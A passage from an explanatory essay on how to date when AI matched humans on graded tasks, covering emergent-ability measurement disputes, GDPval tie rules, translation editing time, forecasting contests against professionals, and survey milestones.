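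Researchers have long argued about such effects in large language models. Some abilities seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones, and researchers called them emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that these apparent jumps usually came from how performance was measured. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the scoring rule requires every digit to be right, accuracy is roughly *p*<sup>5</sup>, where *p* is the chance of getting each digit right. Accuracy can stay near zero while *p* improves steadily.

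"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden improvements come from the way answers are scored, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers made the sudden improvement look smooth. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time gets only about one in 400 five-digit answers right. On a 100-question test it will probably score zero and seem unable to do the task at all.

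Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on these tests appeared under one of two measures. One gives credit only if the output matches the answer exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities themselves.

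Later researchers accepted the arithmetic but disputed how much it explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where jumps remain, including French–English translation. It also criticises the formula for detecting jumps, which divides the total improvement by a typical step. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most people would call the last step a jump.

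*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability that models gave to the right answer began to rise at the same point, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation for the late improvement.

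Chance may also partly explain why progress can look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Many of the models either learned to add longer numbers than they had practised on or largely failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump, even though the average over many models rises fairly smoothly. The researchers still saw the two groups when they used a continuous measure.

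Averages can also hide sudden progress. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how well models predicted individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model typically predicted a given token badly for a long time, improved quickly, and then levelled off. Different tokens improved at different times, so the average error across all tokens fell smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) likewise tracks individual examples to find advances that the average conceals.

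The same thing could happen in translation. When a system starts to translate whole articles instead of single sentences, it might stop changing the name of an app from one sentence to the next. That would be a sudden improvement for a reader who needs to follow who did what. But the average score might move by less than a point, because most sentences don't contain such a name.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. For individual cases, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly advises trusting a jump more if it still appears under a different measure. The same advice applies to slow progress. A flat line on one graph is weak evidence that a machine has stopped improving, particularly if the scores are near zero or a ceiling.

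### Will the date become clear later?

On an optimistic reading, each graded task has a crossing date that is hard to see while machines and humans are close but will become clear as the machines' lead grows. Chess seems to support this, since hardly anyone now doubts that programs play better than people.

Chess programs' growing lead showed that they had passed humans, but not whether to date the crossing to 1997 or 2006. The choice makes little difference to how fast progress in chess looks, since the crossing took 40 years by one date and 49 by the other. On ImageNet, moving the end date three years later would double the crossing time.

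The other reading is that there is no single date, because "better" can mean more accurate, more fluent or something else, and a machine can surpass humans in one sense years before another. Even with more data to make each date more exact, the dates would still differ.

The two readings agree in practice if machines eventually pass people in every sense that anyone cares about. The crossing then has a first defensible date and a last one, and after the last one machines are better by any of those standards. In chess, the two dates were about nine years apart. On Switchboard, the period between them began in 2016 and may not have ended by 2022, when it was still unclear whether a machine had beaten the most careful human work.

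Even in a game, a growing lead over humans doesn't guarantee that AI will eventually surpass them in worst-case play. Go programs continued to improve after 2017, but they had not reached that point by 2024, when specially trained opponents could still beat them.

Translation is somewhere in the middle of this period. Machines beat the human reference in most of WMT's language pairs in 2025, but in 2026 people seemed level with the best machines or slightly ahead. So some of the defensible dates for translation have passed, at least for some languages, and others probably have not.

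## Can a test of graded work be built to give a clear date?

A test gives a clearer date if its designers choose the scale, the humans for comparison, the judge and the items before they see any results. IBM's speech researchers chose which of three human transcribers to use as the benchmark only after scoring all three. Some newer tests had more of these choices fixed beforehand, and a few of their results show to within months when AI passed humans.

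### Votes turned into ratings

The most direct way to imitate chess is to let people vote. A judge sees two answers to the same request, without knowing who or what produced them, and picks the better one. A program treats each vote as a game and calculates ratings much as Elo does. Public "arena" websites rank chatbots this way, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* applies the method to office work. The company gives AI models 220 tasks from 44 occupations, lets them browse the web and run commands on a computer, and turns blind comparisons of their output into ratings. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the leaderboard's highest rating, 1890.

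A leaderboard that compares models only with each other can't show when they surpassed humans, even if it ranks the models perfectly. Its ratings can't be compared with a human's until someone enters professional work in the same contest. The ratings of chess programs that play only each other have the same limitation.

If the organisers of such a contest added translations by professionals, a lead of 100 points would mean that the judges preferred one side's work 64% of the time. Other judges might produce a different lead. Suppose lawyers choose the machine's translation of a contract 30% of the time and editors choose it 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the machine gets 45% of the votes and a rating 35 points below the human's. If three-quarters of the voters are editors, it gets 52.5% and a rating 17 points above. The machine could therefore pass the human just because more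 editors had joined the website.

Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose three judges rank a human translation and two machine translations, A and B, from best to worst. The first judge's order is human, A, B, the second's is A, B, human, and the third's is B, human, A. The human then beats A by two votes to one, A beats B, and B beats the human, each by the same margin. The program gives all three the same rating, although B beat the human and A lost to the human.

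Blind voting fixes what the judges see and how a program counts their votes. It leaves open who votes, which tasks are used and which humans the AI competes against. If the judges may vote for whatever they like best, it also leaves "better" undefined.

### Professional work and the problem of ties

The tasks on that leaderboard come from GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025 that does compare models with humans. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) bases the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 1,320 tasks from nine sectors of the US economy. A model has to produce what a manager or client would receive, such as a document, a set of slides or a spreadsheet. Experts compare it with a professional's version and choose the better one, or call a tie.

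This settles the humans, the judges and the tasks in advance, and OpenAI's results give an unusually precise date. A model's headline score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. GPT-4o, released about 15 months before the test, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. When the test launched, CoinGeek reported 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model. By mid-December GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9%, according to Arora, and OpenAI's updated results in 2026 put the top model at roughly 74%. If 50% is the line, models crossed it between late September and mid-December 2025.

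But 50% is an odd threshold when ties count as successes. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the professionals, and the experts call a tie in 20% of comparisons. The model wins 40% and loses 40%, so it scores 60%. With the same share of ties, a model that scores 50% wins only 30% of comparisons and loses half.

The tie rule moves the date by an amount that depends on how fast the models are improving. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1, the best reported score rose by about 2.2 points a month. Between September and December 2025 it rose by almost nine. If ties stay at 20%, the delays are as follows:

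| Meaning of "parity" | Headline score needed | Delay at 2.2 points a month | Delay at 9 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals win no more than half | 50% | – | – |
| The model wins as often as it loses | 60% | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| The model wins half outright | 70% | 9 months | 2.2 months |

The 20% is invented, but the published scores still allow some conclusions. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, so the professionals won the other 29.1% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 therefore won more often than it lost unless the experts called a tie in at least 41.8% of comparisons, which seems unlikely. It won more than half outright only if ties were below 20.9%. Arora calls the 70.9% a "win rate", which a reader could easily take to mean outright wins.

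Ties also make the result for Claude Opus 4.1 look closer than it was, because its 47% score includes them. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, the model won 37% and the professionals won 53%. Over 220 tasks with one verdict each, that is 81 wins to 117. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

Even with a fair rule for ties, a preference doesn't record how much better one piece of work is. Suppose a model's budget is slightly clearer than the accountant's in 95 cases out of 100, but leaves out the payroll in the other five. The model wins 95% of the comparisons, but few companies would want it to prepare their budgets unchecked. Grading a single finished document also doesn't test whether a model can find out what a client wants by asking questions, as people do in many jobs. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned tests with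 more industries and interactive work.

### Seconds spent correcting a translation

Translated, a translation company that also develops machine translation, measures how long professional translators take to correct machine output in its software, instead of asking for opinions. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines "time to edit" as the time a translator spends on a segment divided by its number of words. The company has collected over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers.

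Translated's human benchmark is the time top professionals need to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. This is about one second a word, according to MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average time to check and correct machine translations had fallen from 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds, and would reach one second in around five years. The company's earlier press release, *The speed of progress towards singularity in AI*, had forecast about six years. Both forecasts point to roughly 2028.

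The benchmark and the forecast both come from Translated, which has a commercial interest in them. The two-second average is also almost four years old, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

The benchmark is based on a flawless human translation, but Translated's figures suggest that these are uncommon. Machine output has about 50 errors per thousand words. After a top translator corrects it, about ten remain, and a second professional reduces them to five. The 50 errors add one second of editing per word, so if every error adds the same amount of time, each adds about 20 seconds. A colleague's translation with ten errors per thousand words would then take 1.2 seconds per word to edit. If the trend between the 2015 and 2023 figures continued in a straight line, machines would match that colleague about a year before they reached the official benchmark.

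The company Translated reports that the trend has been surprisingly straight so far, but it can't stay straight forever, because checking a translation requires reading it. If the time above the one-second benchmark instead shrinks by a constant proportion, as often happens near a limit, the same two figures imply that the average wouldn't come within a tenth of a second of the benchmark until the early 2040s.

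A more serious problem is that Translated leaves out every sentence the translator didn't change because, it says, they provide no information about editing time. Suppose half of all sentences need no changes and take one second a word, while the other half take three. The true average is two seconds, but the published average is three. If the machine improves until 80% of sentences need no changes and the rest still take three seconds a word, the true average falls to 1.4 seconds while the published average stays at three.

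The same rule makes it hard to see how the published average could ever reach one second, because a sentence that somebody has read and changed should take longer than one that they only read. Translated also excludes sentences that took over ten seconds a word, which might include some of the worst translations. The average covers only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. These exclusions may be reasonable for following a trend over several years, but the company's crossing date applies only to the sentences that remain.

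Time to edit has a clear practical meaning, because an agency that pays translators cares how long they take. The agency doesn't need to decide how to weigh accuracy against fluency, since both kinds of problem take time to fix. But translators still decide what is worth fixing, and a translator who accepts clumsier sentences works faster. Translated says the quality of their finished work hardly changed over the period, which suggests that their standards didn't fall.

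### Forecasts scored by events

Forecasts can be scored against actual events instead of by a judge. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked people and AI systems questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, but once it is known, a program can score every forecast by the same formula.

Somebody still has to choose the scoring formula. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty events a 99.9% chance, another gives each an 85% chance, and nineteen of them happen. The confident forecaster has the better Brier total, 1.00 against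 1.15, but the cautious one has the better logarithmic total, −4.98 against −6.93, because the logarithmic formula penalizes a near-certain forecast very heavily when it fails.

The formula also doesn't specify which humans the AI is compared with. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot already in first place on August 20, with 661 points to the best human's 621.

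Winning the Cup means beating every person who entered, but entrants vary in skill and effort. When an AI system first finished in the top ten, in 2025, Ben Wilson of Metaculus gave several reasons for caution, quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). There were only 60 questions, most contestants were amateurs, and some answered only a handful. Contestants also earned points for coverage, which favours a program that always keeps its forecasts updated.

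Casual entrants can make a mediocre system look excellent. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, describes a bot that came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, which put it in the top 7%. But it also came 37th among the 51 contestants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group.

Metaculus therefore runs a separate comparison with ten professional forecasters. It combines their forecasts into one, does the same for the ten best bots, and scores both teams on the same questions. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the team scores are from the bots' point of view, so a negative number means that the professionals did better:

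| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap between the bots and the professionals is far from significant (*p* = 0.935), so the two groups finished level. Over roughly the same months, bots won the Cup outright. Both results can be right, because the professionals are harder to beat than most Cup contestants. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every bot in the summer.

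The spring results, analysed in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), show how much the scale matters even with the same people and questions. The results on 99 questions were compatible with the bots being anywhere from 4.9 points behind the professionals on average to 2.4 points ahead, and Metaculus warns against reading this as a tie. Yet the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and a split that uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred if the two teams were equally likely to win each question.

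This happened because the bots often won by more when they did win. Suppose a professional gives three events a 90% chance and a bot gives them 70%, and two of the three happen. The professional has the better Brier score on two of the three questions, but the bot has the better total, 0.67 to 0.83, because the professional was badly wrong once. The professionals would have been clear winners in the spring under a GDPval-style count of preferences, but the teams were nearly equal on points.

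The result also depends on which bots are included. The best bot alone scored −4.51 in the spring, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The claim that AI has matched professional forecasters therefore applies to a team of leading bots, which somebody has to select. Metaculus picks them by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

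ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with another kind of human baseline, superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, one system ranked higher than the superforecasters' median forecast.

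But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that these estimates grow less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

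Even the published number for an old human baseline can change. According to *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench's market scores, the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their underlying score had not changed. The index depends on an anchor value, which had risen by 36.9%. *The copier line* proposes the market price as a stricter standard, since forecasters could see and copy it. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

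The disagreement about forecasting is still small compared with the one about translation. Language models had overtaken the average member of the public by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, and the claims about superforecasters and the Cup followed in July and September 2026. The bots' score against the professionals rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, or about two points a month. This rapid improvement helps narrow down the date, because the uncertainty in the spring result equals only about two months of progress at that rate.

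These dates apply to questions about single events, which forecasters call traditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best humans on these questions, but asks how well it does on other kinds. One example is a conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, no later event shows whether the forecast was right, so the forecast again needs a judge.

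### Milestones worded in advance

Researchers can also write down what would count as success years before a machine gets there. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Thirty-two were narrow tasks, including translation and transcription. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged which of them had been met, and listed the median forecasts:

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Levermore's verdict |
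|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "as well as bilingual humans" | 3 years | 7 years | 15 years | Not met |
| Transcribe as well as humans | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Met |

The researchers expected translation around 2023 and transcription around 2026. Hans's (2017) report on the survey, in *When Machines Overtake Us*, gives 2024 for translation. By Levermore's verdicts, the transcription milestone came first.

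A reader reached the opposite verdict on both. Commenting on a forum copy of Levermore's article, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the reader counted transcription as not met because machines didn't seem close to the best human transcribers. Levermore answered that the milestone only required a machine to do as well as "a typical human". The original wording had set that standard, but the reader had remembered it differently.

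But the milestone also required "a variety of accents in a noisy environment". Levermore relied on OpenAI's report that its Whisper system was very close to professional transcribers on English speech. Another commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording with several accents, thought it did worse than a typical person would, and also judged the milestone not met. One recording is very little evidence, but it was the kind the milestone described.

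On translation, they agreed about the wording but had almost no evidence. The reader who counted it as met had run a few quick tests with ChatGPT. Levermore had asked three friends, two of them bilingual but unskilled in translation, whether they were better than AI at translating web pages, and all three thought so. Levermore called this questionable. They would have learned much more from a modest test with bilingual people and blind raters.

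The survey's definition of success was also hard to apply, because it counted a milestone as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done, so Levermore counted only public achievements and accepted that this would miss some. Levermore judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% range of seven to fifteen.

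Even a game, StarCraft, was hard to judge. Levermore first counted the milestone as met, then changed the verdict after readers pointed out that AlphaStar had beaten professionals but not clearly the very best player. The milestone referred to the best human players, which could mean professionals in general or only the very best player.

AI Impacts repeated nearly the same questions in later surveys, including one that polled 2,778 researchers and is described in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The similar wording lets readers compare forecasts from different years, but respondents may still disagree about what machines can already do. According to Levermore, the median respondent to the 2022 survey still placed in the future many milestones that Levermore had judged already met. Some respondents may not have followed the latest results, and others may have read the milestones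 more strictly.

Wording a milestone in advance prevents people from raising or lowering the standard after a machine succeeds. To give a date, the wording would also have had to specify the test and the judge. The transcription milestone, for example, could have specified a set of noisy recordings, kept private until a laboratory asked to be tested, and a group of ordinary people paid to transcribe them.

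### What a dated claim should state

Anyone who announces that a machine has reached parity on a certain date should state at least five things: the task, the population of humans, the judge, the margin and the error policy. For the letters from Portuguese landlords, the statement might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Translating 500 unpublished letters from landlords in Lisbon, all originally written in Portuguese, into English |
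| Humans | A random sample of translators with at least five years' professional experience, each with a dictionary, an hour per letter and no machine translation |
| Judge | Three bilingual tenancy lawyers per letter, who read all of it, don't know who translated it and score it from 0 to 100 |
| Margin | The machine's average may be at most two points below the humans' average, and the data must rule out a larger gap |
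| Error policy | A letter with a wrong sum, a wrong date or a missing "not" scores zero, whoever translated it |

Microsoft's 2018 paper on translating Chinese news described its task, human translators and judges in detail, but didn't set how close the scores had to be to count as equivalent. GDPval's headline score has a 50% threshold, but gives no extra weight to disastrous errors.

The error policy can decide the result by itself. Suppose the machine and the translators both average 90 points on letters without a serious mistake, but the machine makes such a mistake in 4% of letters and the translators in 1%. If these letters score zero, the averages are 86.4 and 89.1, and the machine falls short by more than the two-point margin. If a letter with a serious mistake loses only 30 points, the averages are 88.8 and 89.7, and the machine reaches parity. A tenant who could lose a deposit over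 a wrong date would probably want the stricter policy, while someone who only needs to know what a letter is about might accept the looser one.

A pass shows only that the machine had reached parity by the day of the test. To date when machines first reached parity, the testers also need an earlier test that the best machines of the time failed. If they run the test every six months, they can date it to a six-month period, apart from sampling error. They need new texts each time, as WMT does. Since these may vary in difficulty, the translators also have to take every test, which is the expensive part.
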